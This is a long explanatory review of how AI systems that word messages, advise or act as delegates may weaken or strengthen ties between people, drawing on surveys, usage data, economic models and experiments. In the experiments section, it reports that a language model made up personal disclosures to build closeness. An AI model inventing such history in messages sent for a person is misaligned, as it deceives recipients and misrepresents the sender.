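# Effects of AI intermediaries on ties between people and on community cohesion

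## What AI intermediaries are and which ties are at stake

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between two people who would otherwise deal with each other directly. It may write one person's message to the other, advise that person on what to do, or act for them, for instance by booking an appointment or haggling over a price. People have long used go-betweens such as matchmakers, letting agents and booking websites, but one cheap AI system can handle almost any exchange in text or speech, including those that were too small or too personal to hire help for.

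Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) reports a national poll from May 2026 in which 69% of US adults said that AI will weaken bonds between people, either a lot (33%) or somewhat (36%). Far fewer people report harm to their own relationships. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 7% said chatbots hurt their relationships, 6% said chatbots help them and 35% said chatbots do neither. Nearly all the rest do not use chatbots. Both surveys record only opinions, and from only one person in each relationship.

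In a hypothetical example, a pipe leaks under the kitchen sink of a couple who rent a flat with their child. One partner has an AI system draft a reply to the landlord's last email, reads it, changes a line and sends it. The landlord agrees to pay for a plumber. The other partner asks the system which local plumber to ring. It compares prices and reviews and recommends one, and he makes the call. The plumber can only come on an evening when two old friends were due for dinner. An agent with access to the couple's calendar and messages writes to the friends and moves the dinner to another evening, and the couple learn of it from a notification. Later, the same agent bargains over a used bicycle for the child. The seller has an agent too, and the two programs settle the price and pick-up time before either person has written to the other.

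### Wording, advising and delegating

AI words the message to the landlord. Tenant and landlord are still in contact, and the tenant has seen every sentence, but the landlord is reading phrasing that is only partly the tenant's. AI has an advisory role in the plumber example. The phone call is an ordinary one between two people, but a ranking helped decide which plumber to call, and nobody asked the neighbour downstairs, who used to be the person to ask about plumbers.

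In the dinner example, AI acts as a delegate, which means it negotiates or books for a person without asking them to approve each step. The friends have arranged the dinner through the couple's calendar, without communicating with the couple. In the bicycle example, both sides use a delegate, so the people have no contact until the handover on the doorstep.

The same product can work in more than one of these modes. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops to ask for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity, carries on by itself once a user has started it. The user's habits also matter, since somebody who approves every draft without reading it is in effect using a delegate. A workable test is whether the user sees and agrees to each message or commitment before it reaches the other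 person, though the network scientists Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use a stricter definition of delegation.

People who are new to AI intermediaries seem to want one that advises them before they want one that acts for them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants considered agents for household energy choices. All of them initially preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more independence as they came to trust it.

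Unlike an intermediary, an AI companion is a system that someone uses as a social partner, so it replaces the other person and does not interact with them. Pew Research Center found that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. The same chatbot can be a companion or an intermediary, depending on how it is used. Someone who chats with it on a lonely evening is using it as a companion, but if she asks it how to apologise to her sister, it becomes an intermediary because the advice will affect their relationship. Pew's 10% probably includes both uses. Findings about companions, such as those on loneliness, cannot be applied to intermediaries without separate evidence.

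### Ties, social capital and tacit knowledge

A tie is a lasting relationship between two people through which contact, help, advice or information passes. In *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that a tie's strength combines the time two people spend on it, its emotional intensity, how much they confide in each other, and the services they do for one another. The couple's tie to their dinner guests is strong by all four measures. Their tie to the landlord, which consists of a few messages a year and a handshake when the lease comes up for renewal, is weak.

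Granovetter argued that weak ties matter more than their emotional strength would suggest. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, while acquaintances move in other circles and bring new information from them, especially about jobs. The buyer and seller of the bicycle don't have a tie yet, but their families live near each other and have children a year or two apart in age, and a conversation about gears and brakes is one way such people become acquainted.

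Social capital means the resources that people have through their ties. The political scientist Robert Putnam made the term widely known with *Bowling Alone* (2000), where he distinguished bonding from bridging social capital. Bonding social capital lies in ties among people who are close or alike, such as friends who would take a couple's child for a night if one of the parents were in hospital. Bridging social capital lies in ties that cross groups. For example, the couple may be on first-name terms with a plumber who often comes to their home and lives in a part of the city where they know nobody else. Weak ties and bridging ties overlap but are not the same, since a cousin whom one sees every five years is a weak tie who bridges very little.

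Community cohesion is the extent to which the people in a place or group trust each other, have ties, take part and act together. It is a property of the whole place or group rather than of a pair, and researchers have built several competing scales for it. In the couple's building, cohesion would show in how tenants respond if every flat has the same bad pipes. Tenants who talk on the stairs will find this out and may write to the landlord jointly. If each tenant's agent instead gets a prompt and courteous answer about one leak, the tenants may never discuss the problem with each other.

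Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words, and that they learn by doing things and dealing with others. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. After several years of phone calls, the couple have a feel for when the landlord is about to give way and when pressing him will only make him stubborn. Neither could write this down as an instruction for an agent, and a tenant who had used an agent to deal with the landlord from the start would not have learned it.

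### How far delegation has gone

Products on sale in late 2026 can do much of what the couple's agent does. The journalist Jeremy Caplan was testing a dozen of them in October. In one week, they booked a train ticket and prepared briefings on overnight email, and some of them act without waiting for a prompt (Caplan, 2026, *How I’m Using AI Agents*). In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, from November 2026, a working mother in San Francisco describes using an agent to return online purchases and make an appointment with her electricity company, which saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes. Businesses have begun to react. Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer of Emory Healthcare, expects patients to send agents to book their appointments and thinks that health systems must either block these agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents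 are coming for appointment scheduling*).

*40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults, of whom 8% used AI agents. The 40% would hand over at least one everyday task from a list, but no single task came close to that share. Twelve percent would let an agent book a restaurant, 11% buy groceries and 10% run a smart home. Only 18% called agents a good idea. Channel V Media, the public relations firm behind the survey, sells help with appearing in AI answers. It has not disclosed how many tasks were on the list, and a longer list would by itself raise the 40%.

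Usage records don't rely on people's memories or predictions. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed OpenAI's own data on Codex, its agent for programming and office work. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, but fewer than 1% of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users on organisations' plans. These figures are a poor proxy for how much people delegate their dealings with each other to AI. They miss some actions that ChatGPT takes for its users, and they include Codex work that is mostly software production involving no second person.

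Perplexity's records come closer. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), in *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, classified the requests that a random sample of 100,000 users made to Comet's agent between July and October 2025. More than half of the requests (55%) were for personal purposes, but few of them touched another person:

| Request to the agent | Share of all requests |
|---|---|
| Coursework | 12.86% |
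| Shopping for goods | 8.94% |
| Social media and messaging, including reading and searching | 6.69% |
| Shopping for services | 1.03% |
| Managing a calendar | 0.91% |
| Sending email | 0.55% |
| Restaurants | 0.38% |

The last four rows, which would include the plumber, the moved dinner and the reply to the landlord, add up to less than 3%. Even that overstates the share of such tasks, because a search for a restaurant counts as much as a booking. But the users were early adopters on desktop computers, a year before the products that Caplan tested, and the mix of tasks may have changed since.

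Some AI agents and chatbots take the place of a paid person. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports that in a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, 4.5% of respondents said they used AI instead of hiring a human, equivalent to about 12 million people.

None of these sources counts dealings between two people that an agent carried out, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) adds that existing studies rely mostly on US-based platforms and cover little about Chinese ones. Estimates differ even for plain chatbots. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in the past week, while Pew Research Center found three months earlier that 49% used chatbots at all. By late 2026, it is probably the case that many people let AI word their messages or advise them, and that only a small minority had a delegate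 dealing with others for them.

### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, give the most detailed picture of how much people would delegate to AI. Between April and July 2026 they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 short task descriptions across nine areas of life, and each respondent judged one randomly chosen task from every area, for 2,601 judgements in total. The main question was how much of the task the respondent would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from 0 (none) through 2 (a moderate amount) to 4 (the entire amount).

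| Area of life | Mean score | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels, chasing lost baggage |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, scheduling appointments |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 | Studying a language |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, planning small repairs |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling subscriptions |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Reviewing job applicants, drafting performance reviews |
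| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | Working out what symptoms mean |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing, editing video |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | Journaling, finding ways to cope with stress |

Eight of the nine areas lie within half a point of each other, so the clearest result is the reluctance over mental health, where 31.8% of answers were "none". Communication had the largest share of people who would hand over everything, at 25.3%, but this gives little reason to worry about friendships. Four of the five communication tasks (translating, summarising conversations, making appointments with providers and talking to customer service) have little to do with anybody close. The fifth was drafting messages, and its description does not specify who will receive them.

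Trust in the agent had the strongest association with willingness, after adjustment for the area of life and respondents' backgrounds. Each step up the five-step trust scale went with 0.473 points more desired automation. Having used AI for the task before went with 0.164 points more. Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling had a real but small association with wanting less automation, at 0.077 points per step, so the most worried wanted about 0.3 points less than the unworried.

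Respondents also rated how much each task influences the wellbeing of people they care about, and this rating had no detectable link with willingness to delegate (a coefficient of −0.019, p = 0.39). People reluctant to delegate a task may be protecting their own enjoyment more than the other person's interests. This is weak evidence, however, because many of the 45 tasks, such as adjusting the heating, hardly involve another person.

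Respondents who wanted some AI involvement also described in their own words what they wanted. Of the usable answers, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, 48.0% asked the AI to do the task itself, and a quarter asked for both. For appointment scheduling, 76.8% wanted the AI to do the task. Wheeler and colleagues interpret these answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person makes the final decision. Only 8.8% of answers explicitly reserved a right to review or approve, although an open question will miss conditions that people take for granted.

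A scenario survey like this one records what people think they would do, not what they do after an agent has saved them an afternoon or embarrassed them in front of a friend. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI (61.9% had a positive view of it), and each task drew fewer than 60 answers on average, too few to compare one task with another. Most importantly, the survey measured only people's willingness to delegate. It did not ask the landlord or the friends for their views, and it cannot show how delegating affects the tie afterwards.

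### Compared with what, for whom, and for which ties

The question is how using an AI intermediary changes the number, strength and content of people's ties, compared with the ties the same people would otherwise have had.

Whether an agent reduces human contact depends on what people would have done without it. If the couple would have booked a restaurant through a web form, they lose no human contact when an agent fills it in, but they lose a conversation if they would have phoned the owner. Sometimes people would not have dealt with anyone. The woman CBS News interviewed used to give up on her returns because they were too annoying, so the agent brought about a transaction that would not otherwise have taken place.

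Researchers cannot observe what people who use AI would have done without it, so they estimate this from a comparison group. Controlled experiments randomly assign people to use AI or do without it. Where that is impossible, a common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in places exposed to a new service, for example, with the change in places that were not. Suppose neighbours' visits fall from ten a month to seven in towns that get a new booking service, and from ten to nine in towns that do not. The estimated effect is (7 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −2, or two fewer visits a month. This estimate depends on the assumption that visits would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns without the service.

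Studies also measure closeness or trust on many different scales. To compare results, researchers often report the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread). If people rate a friend's closeness at 4.6 on average after an AI-written message and 5.0 after a human-written one, with a standard deviation of 0.8, then d is −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

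The answer may differ for each person involved in the same exchange. The couple save time that week, but their friends may mind hearing from an agent, and the neighbour downstairs, who doesn't use one, is no longer asked about plumbers. Effects on bystanders like the neighbour are called spillovers, and a study that follows only users will miss them.

The effect of delegation may also differ between ties. Someone who avoids a forty-minute call to an electricity company could spend that time with their dinner guests, which would reduce contact with strangers and strengthen a close tie. Delegating contact with a landlord or plumber in the same way could erode weak ties that no one had thought of as relationships. Ties that never form, like the one between the two families in the bicycle example, are the hardest to study because neither family would know to report the loss.

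## Theories of how delegation could weaken or strengthen ties

Most of the theory relevant to AI delegates predates them. Sociologists and economists have long studied what happens to ties when people stop needing each other for practical things, usually because a shop, a bank or a government office has taken over what relatives and neighbours used to do. Their work contains four arguments for expecting delegation to weaken ties, based on chance contact, favours, effort and local knowledge, but all four rest on premises that could be false.

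### Ties as by-products of errands

People usually ring a plumber or knock on a neighbour's door because they want a pipe mended, and any tie that grows out of the contact is a side effect. The American sociologist James Coleman thought that most social capital forms this way. In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), he describes a housing project in an eastern US city during the Second World War, where bad construction had left residents with faulty plumbing and crumbling pavements. They organised to confront the builders, and the organisation remained after the problems were solved. Residents were then happier with the supply of teenage babysitters than they had been in their old neighbourhoods, although the project had fewer teenagers.

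Someone who asks a neighbour for help with a leaking pipe takes on an obligation. Coleman points out that this also benefits the neighbour, who can ask for a favour in return later. The argument also assumes that the person asking ignores this benefit and thinks only about fixing the pipe. If he can do that alone or through an official channel, he will, and he adds nothing to the community's stock of obligations. An AI agent that finds a plumber in ten seconds makes it easier not to ask the neighbour.

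Coleman had some evidence that such ties matter to third parties. In a sample of 4,000 US public school students, the estimated dropout rate over the last two years of high school was 11.8% if the family had not moved since fifth grade, 16.7% if it had moved once and 23.1% if it had moved twice. He attributed this to the ties between parents that each move breaks. But families sometimes move because of trouble that could itself harm a child's schooling, and his controls for income and family structure would account for only part of that.

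The argument also assumes that nothing replaces the lost contact, and this premise is the easiest to attack. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut liked to go out and buy one envelope at a time, a story that Snopes (2024) traced to a television interview. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) cite it in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a set of workshop slides about AI agents in markets, as a counterpoint to their own enthusiasm, because what economists count as a cost of buying can be part of the pleasure. They conclude that people will go on buying envelopes in person if they want to. People who want company can also spend the time they save on errands with others, for example by joining a choir.

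Coleman's reasoning suggests the reply that Vonnegut's outing depended on the shop staying open and on other people being there for their own reasons. People who arrange their company deliberately may also choose others like themselves, so the choir might provide as much contact as before, but not with a plumber from another part of the city. Economists who studied the arrival of formal lenders in Indian communities have built a model of chance meetings along these lines.

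### Favours between people who expect to need each other again

The neighbour downstairs can stop a leak, and the couple can feed her cat when she is away. The helper gives something up now and benefits only later, so a purely self-interested neighbour helps only if she expects enough in return. Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Gift-Giving, Quasi-Credit and Reciprocity*, use this condition to model how people in rural communities insure one another against swings in income.

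*Reciprocal Exchange* (Kranton, 1996) models what happens to the exchange of favours when people can also buy what they need from strangers. In the model, anyone who refuses to help loses their partner and has to rely on the market. This punishment becomes milder as more people join the market, because buyers and sellers find each other faster. As the market grows, partners therefore stop doing the most demanding favours first. If people need many different things, favours can stop altogether, even where everyone would be better off keeping them.

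A simpler version with invented numbers shows how this could happen to the couple and their neighbour. A favour is worth b = 10 to the person who gets it, and the helper loses c = 4 by giving it. Each month, each side needs a favour with probability p = 0.2. A benefit next month counts for 0.9 times as much as the same benefit today (the discount factor), because people are impatient and somebody might move away. Hiring help instead has a net value of v, which is 10 minus the price and the trouble of finding someone.

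If both sides keep helping, each can expect p × (b − c) a month. If one refuses, the favours end and each side hires help, which is worth p × v a month. Refusing therefore saves 4 today and loses p × (b − c − v) in every later month. The discounted months add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so helping pays as long as

c ≤ 9 × p × (b − c − v)

With a price of 6, the outcome depends on the cost of searching:

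| Search cost | Net value of hiring (v) | Right side of the condition | Does helping last, at a cost of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7.2 | Yes |
| 0 | 4 | 3.6 | No |

An agent that removes the search cost entirely ends the favours, even though a hired job costs 2 more than a favour. Each neighbour now has less to lose by refusing to help, and knows the same is true of the other. Each neighbour's average monthly gain falls from 1.2 (0.2 × 6) to 0.8 (0.2 × 4), although neither has acted foolishly. It is less clear whether society as a whole loses, because the price of 6 is the plumber's income. If the plumber's time and trouble are worth less than 4, the plumber gains more than the neighbours lose.

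Small changes to the example can reverse its result. Helping stops only if the agent removes about 94% of the search cost. The example also leaves out affection and holds prices fixed. If helping gives the helper pleasure worth 0.15, the favours continue even when the search cost is zero. If plumbers respond to the extra demand by charging 6.25, helping becomes worthwhile again, but if competition pushes the price down to 5, helping is more certain to stop. Neighbours who gossip can also punish a refusal more severely than one partner can, as Kranton notes of networks in which everyone knows each other.

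The model's most serious omissions are affection and gratitude. Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Gachter (1997), in *Reciprocity as a Contract Enforcement Device*, cite many experiments in which people returned favours and punished unfairness. They also found strong effects of reciprocity themselves when both sides of a market could respond to each other. Serge-Christophe Kolm, in *Reciprocity* (2006), distinguishes returning favours out of liking or a sense of balance from continuing to exchange favours out of self-interest, which he does not count as proper reciprocity. The model describes only self-interested exchange, so by Kolm's standard it leaves out proper reciprocity.

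However, gratitude protects ties better where one person has already helped the other. Kolm observes that people come to like those who deliberately help them. The neighbour has already helped the couple, but a tenant who moves in next year and uses an AI agent may never ask her for anything, and so may never come to like her in this way.

Kranton's historical example is the !Kung, a foraging people of the Kalahari Desert whose hunters shared meat from large kills and who kept up gift partnerships outside the family. The anthropologist John Yellen reported that after Botswana's government encouraged trade with them, they began to hoard goods, turned their huts away from each other and moved their hearths indoors. The case fits the model, but trade also brought the !Kung goods they had never been able to get, and they took up farming. An agent that makes it easier to find a plumber is a much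 smaller change.

### Effort as a sign of care

When a friend's father dies, spending half an hour on a letter to her is evidence of care beyond the words themselves, because someone who cared less would not have spent the time. If AI can produce an equally good letter in seconds, people who don't care can send one too, and the friend learns little about how much the sender cares. If she can't tell which letters were written with AI, she may also discount the ones that weren't.

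Economists make the same argument about markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to send direct messages, make offers and apply for jobs in large numbers, although these actions are valuable partly as signals. They think platforms will have to make them costly again, for instance by charging for each post. Horton and colleagues also predict that people will refuse to negotiate with a machine when the other side gives up nothing by negotiating. They suggest that customers ask to speak to a person partly because they know it is expensive for the company.

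When AI saves people effort in writing to friends, they can still show care in other ways. Printed greeting cards spared people the work of composing a verse, and friends who wanted to show more than a card could still visited or cooked. If AI makes letters easy to write, a visit may come to count for more. Some people also care a great deal about their friends but write badly or not at all, and without AI they would send nothing. The argument that delegation weakens ties by removing a sign of care has little force for weak ties, since a landlord doesn't read an email about a leak as a measure of affection. Experiments on AI-written messages have tested parts of this argument.

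### Knowledge learned by dealing with people

Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by writing that "we can know more than we can tell." The economist Friedrich Hayek had made the related argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could gather the knowledge of "time and place" scattered among individuals. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for know-how that belongs to one setting. His examples include the harbour pilot, who takes over from a captain with far more experience of the open sea because the pilot knows that port's currents and traffic.

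One line of reasoning is that some useful knowledge about people and places comes only from dealing with them, so a person who delegates the dealing neither learns it nor passes it on to others nearby. A neighbour might know that one plumber is brusque and badly reviewed but is the only one who understands the building's old valves. An agent working from prices and star ratings would rank him last. Granovetter (2005), in *The Impact of Social Structure on Economic Outcomes*, adds that much information is subtle and hard to verify, so people trust it only when it comes from someone they know.

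Studies of New York's clothing trade offer evidence that the knowledge built up in long business relationships has economic value. In fieldwork at 23 firms, reported in *Social structure and competition in interfirm networks*, Uzzi (1997) found that long-standing partners trusted each other, solved problems together and exchanged detailed information that was hard to put in a contract. A contractor who has sewn for the same designer for years knows details of how a dress should look that aren't in the pattern. Using data on all the city's "better dress" firms, Uzzi (1996) found that firms in networks of close partners survived more often than those that dealt with everyone at arm's length.

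However, Uzzi also reports that the advantage of close ties grew only up to a threshold. Beyond it, close ties harmed firms by leaving them exposed to outside shocks or cutting them off from information beyond their network. A firm past that threshold might do better with an agent that searched more widely.

Hayek's essay also fits this argument poorly, because he thought that prices spare people the need to know each other's circumstances. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users buy less without knowing why. An agent that compares quotes extends that system. AI assistants have already passed some of the unwritten know-how of skilled workers to newer colleagues, and an agent could likewise store every exchange with the landlord and detect the pattern that the couple can only feel. That would preserve the knowledge but keep it inside a product, so the couple could not chat about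 it on the stairs. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether knowledge of a place is valuable only because it is useful or also because people have to talk to each other to get it.

### How delegation could strengthen ties

The argument that delegation could strengthen ties starts from transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and making sure they keep to them. The economist Ronald Coase used these costs in 1937 to explain why firms exist. Shahidi and colleagues argue that they consist largely of human labour and that AI agents will do much of this labour at very low cost. Agents would replace some human go-betweens, but Shahidi and colleagues think the more important effect may be that people undertake things they would never have attempted. For example, an agent could diagnose a leaking sink, find parts, choose a tradesperson and book the visit.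 If the household would otherwise have just put a bucket under the pipe, the agent has brought about a meeting with a plumber.

The same fall in search costs ends the favours in the worked example. Shahidi and colleagues treat search costs as waste, whereas in Kranton's model a difficult market helps keep partners loyal to each other. Both can be right about the same building, since an agent can find the couple a plumber and thereby end their exchange of favours with a neighbour. An agent could also make favours easier, for example by finding out which neighbour is free on Thursday. If this lowered the helper's cost from 4 to 3, the right side of the condition would be 5.4 even with no search cost, and helping would last.

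The simplest way delegation could strengthen ties is by freeing time for them. Shahidi and colleagues expect human effort in markets to shift toward judgement, oversight and "relationship-focused activities", but they offer no evidence for this and mean working roles as much as friendship. People may instead spend the saved time at work or in front of a screen, and two friends can have dinner together only if both are free on the same evening.

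The argument that delegation strengthens ties is stronger for people who find direct contact difficult. A tenant who stammers can have an agent ring the plumber, and a family newly arrived from abroad can exchange translated notes with their neighbours. Without this help, they would often have no contact. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cite research in which practising a difficult conversation with AI made people more confident when they had it with a person, and suggest that anxious people may benefit most. They also warn that persistently handing over interpersonal problems may weaken the skills that relationships need. The agent's call may lead the tenant to talk to the plumber in person, but he may also come to rely on the agent for later calls.

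AI could also introduce people who suit each other better. Shahidi and colleagues discuss a procedure called deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose a charity wants to pair volunteers with older people who would like a weekly visitor. Each volunteer applies to their first choice. Each older person provisionally keeps the applicant they like best and turns the others away. Those volunteers then apply to their next choice, and an older person can drop a provisional match for someone they prefer. When the applications stop, no volunteer and older person would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

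Matching procedures are hard to use when everyone has to rank a long list of strangers. Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could make them practical, in labour markets and elsewhere, by producing the rankings from a paragraph in which each person describes what they want. They also warn that small errors in stating complicated preferences can lead to bad choices, and that applications that take little effort to send can flood the people who receive them. Matching on stated preferences may also produce fewer bridging ties, since people may ask for someone like themselves.

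Finally, some ties are worth losing. The sociologist Alejandro Portes (1998) identified four ways in which social capital does harm:

- **Exclusion of outsiders.** Descendants of Italian, Irish and Polish immigrants used their connections to control New York's construction trades and its fire and police unions.
- **Excessive claims on members.** Successful business owners in Bali faced so many relatives asking for jobs and loans that their firms stopped growing.
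- **Limits on freedom.** In a Maltese village where everyone was neighbour, relative and colleague at once, people had little privacy.
- **Norms that hold members back.** A group that shares hardship can come to treat a member's success as disloyalty.

Kranton also describes how favours in Cairo could hurt people who received none, drawing on research by the political scientist Diane Singerman. Residents used connections to get jobs and subsidised laundry soap, which left less for everyone else and gave them a reason to build their own connections. In her model, favours can persist in this way even where an open market would serve people better. An AI agent that approaches every landlord and employer the same way could help a newcomer with no connections. But it would not help the relatives in Bali, who may have had no insurance other than their claims on a cousin.

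### Warnings from 2026

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how agents should hand out tasks, warns that AI agents may "fragment" teams within organisations and "weaken inter-human relationships" as more delegation passes through them. An agent might, for example, assign work that colleagues used to arrange among themselves. The paper suggests that agents should sometimes give tasks to groups or route them through a suitable person, and that people should be given some tasks an agent could do more efficiently, so that they keep their skills. It presents fragmentation as a risk and offers no data on it. Extending the argument to neighbourhoods takes a further step, because a neighbourhood has no manager who could tell the agents to leave some work for people.

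Denton and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, fear that people who get used to one-sided, frictionless exchanges with AI will bring weaker norms of reciprocity to their dealings with each other. They also repeat a speculation that shared knowledge will shrink as people rely on AI, because people build that knowledge as a by-product of learning things for themselves. This resembles Coleman's argument about social capital. Most of the research they review concerns chatbots as advisers and companions, so it provides little evidence about AI delegates that handle tasks such as booking a plumber.

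Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, are more cautious about how common delegation is. They define it as basing a consequential decision on an AI system's recommendation with little checking or comparison. This differs from having an AI agent negotiate or make bookings, and a person can do either without the other. They find that most existing studies measure what people say they intend or do, which does not establish that delegation in this sense is widespread. Earlier research on automation found people ignoring machines as well as trusting them too much. They write that the task is to find where delegation occurs rather than assume it.

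They propose ways to do so that would also provide evidence about ties. One is to record whether people who repeatedly consult AI seek fewer second opinions. Each second opinion they stop seeking is a conversation with a doctor, a friend or a neighbour that no longer takes place. It would count against their hypothesis if people still searched and consulted others as much as before. They also accept that AI advice may help people who cannot afford a professional. Those people may have had no such conversation to lose.

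### Predictions that separate the two sides

Both sides can expect fewer phone calls to plumbers and fewer questions to the neighbour downstairs, so counting those will not settle the matter. They differ over what happens next:

| What to observe | If delegation weakens ties | If delegation strengthens ties |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on errands | It goes to work, screens or more errands | Some of it goes to friends and family |
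| Planned contact, such as dinners and clubs | It does not make up for lost chance contact | It grows by at least as much as chance contact falls |
| Favours between neighbours | Costly favours disappear first, and newcomers never start | Favours persist, and increase where agents help arrange them |
| People who do not use agents | They get less help and fewer visits where many neighbours use agents | They lose nothing, or hear from more people |
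| Ties across social groups | They shrink, as people keep only the company they choose | They grow, as outsiders reach people who used to be closed to them |
| People who are shy, disabled or new to the language | The agent goes on speaking for them | They have more direct conversations as time passes |
| People who receive delegated messages | They feel less valued and reply with less warmth | They respond as before, or are glad of messages they would not have got |
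| A week in which the agents stop working | People do not know whom to ask | People manage about as well as they did before |

The length of a study could affect which theory it appears to support. A couple who delegate tasks to an AI notice the time they save in the first week, but they may not discover that they have nobody to ask for help until a pipe bursts at night, years after they last knocked on their neighbour's door. A short study of satisfied users would therefore tend to support the theory that delegation strengthens ties, even if it weakens them.

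## Experiments on AI-written messages and AI advice about relationships

A message written with AI's help can affect readers in two ways. Its words may differ from those the sender would have chosen, and readers may think differently of the sender if they know or suspect that AI was involved. In the few experiments that separate these effects, AI's words mostly helped the sender or made little difference, but readers thought less of the sender when they knew the words came from AI.

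### Suggested replies between strangers

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) studied "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that email and messaging programs offer under an incoming message. The technology is old, but the experiment is still unusual because it had real people talk to each other. The researchers recruited 219 pairs of online workers, who discussed a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. Each person was randomly assigned, separately from their partner, to see the suggestions or not. Participants did not know whether their partner had suggestions, or which messages came from suggestions.

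The researchers compared participants whose partners happened to get suggested replies with participants whose partners did not, then scaled the difference by how much the partners used the suggestions. They did this because people who click on suggestions may be friendlier or lazier to begin with than people who don't, which would skew a direct comparison. By this estimate, the more suggested replies someone sent, the more cooperative their partner found them and the closer the partner felt to them. Partners also wrote back in more positive language. The size of these effects is uncertain. For cooperation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a sixth of the estimate to nearly twice the estimate.

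Suspected use of suggestions had the opposite association. Participants guessed afterwards how often their partner had used suggestions, but their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). Those who guessed higher rated their partner as less cooperative, less close and more domineering, regardless of actual use. But the experiment did not randomise suspicion, and participants who found their partner curt may have concluded from this that the partner was using suggestions.

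In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, the team varied the tone of the suggestions. Conversations with negative suggestions were gloomier than those with positive ones (d = 0.35). The gap almost disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages people had clicked on, so the suggestions had hardly affected what people typed themselves. Conversations with Google's own suggestions, which lean positive, were not measurably warmer than conversations without suggestions.

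In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert (2026) had 492 people go through a text version of the "Fast Friends" procedure, which helps strangers get close quickly. Participants received replies that either people or a language model had written beforehand. In the emotional conversations, the model's replies created more closeness than the human ones, provided that participants believed a person had written them. Labeling the replies as AI reduced the closeness but didn't eliminate it.

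Kleinert attributes the model's advantage to how much it disclosed about itself. A language model has no personal history, so it made these disclosures up. If an agent wrote this way on someone's behalf, a new friend might feel closer to that person partly because of events that never happened.

### When the reader knows that AI helped

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) kept the wording of each email the same and varied only what readers knew about it. Each of the 647 US participants imagined receiving one of four ChatGPT-written emails from a person called Alex: a close friend's thank-you, an application to work as a nanny, a cover letter, or feedback on a marketing project. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, thoughtfulness and intelligence. The scores below are standardised, so 0 is the average across all participants.

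| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or AI could have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The gap between the second row and the last is very large (d = 1.69), but it concerns an extreme case, since many people who use AI for a message start from their own draft or edit the result.

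Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested a milder label, "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Their 280 participants imagined planning neighbourhood events with a friend called John, who then thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them. They rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
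|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The losses are still large for thanks (d of about 0.9) and apologies (d of about 1.3). An earlier experiment that Khadpe and colleagues cite found a similar loss for invitations and condolences. The label made no detectable difference for bragging or blaming.

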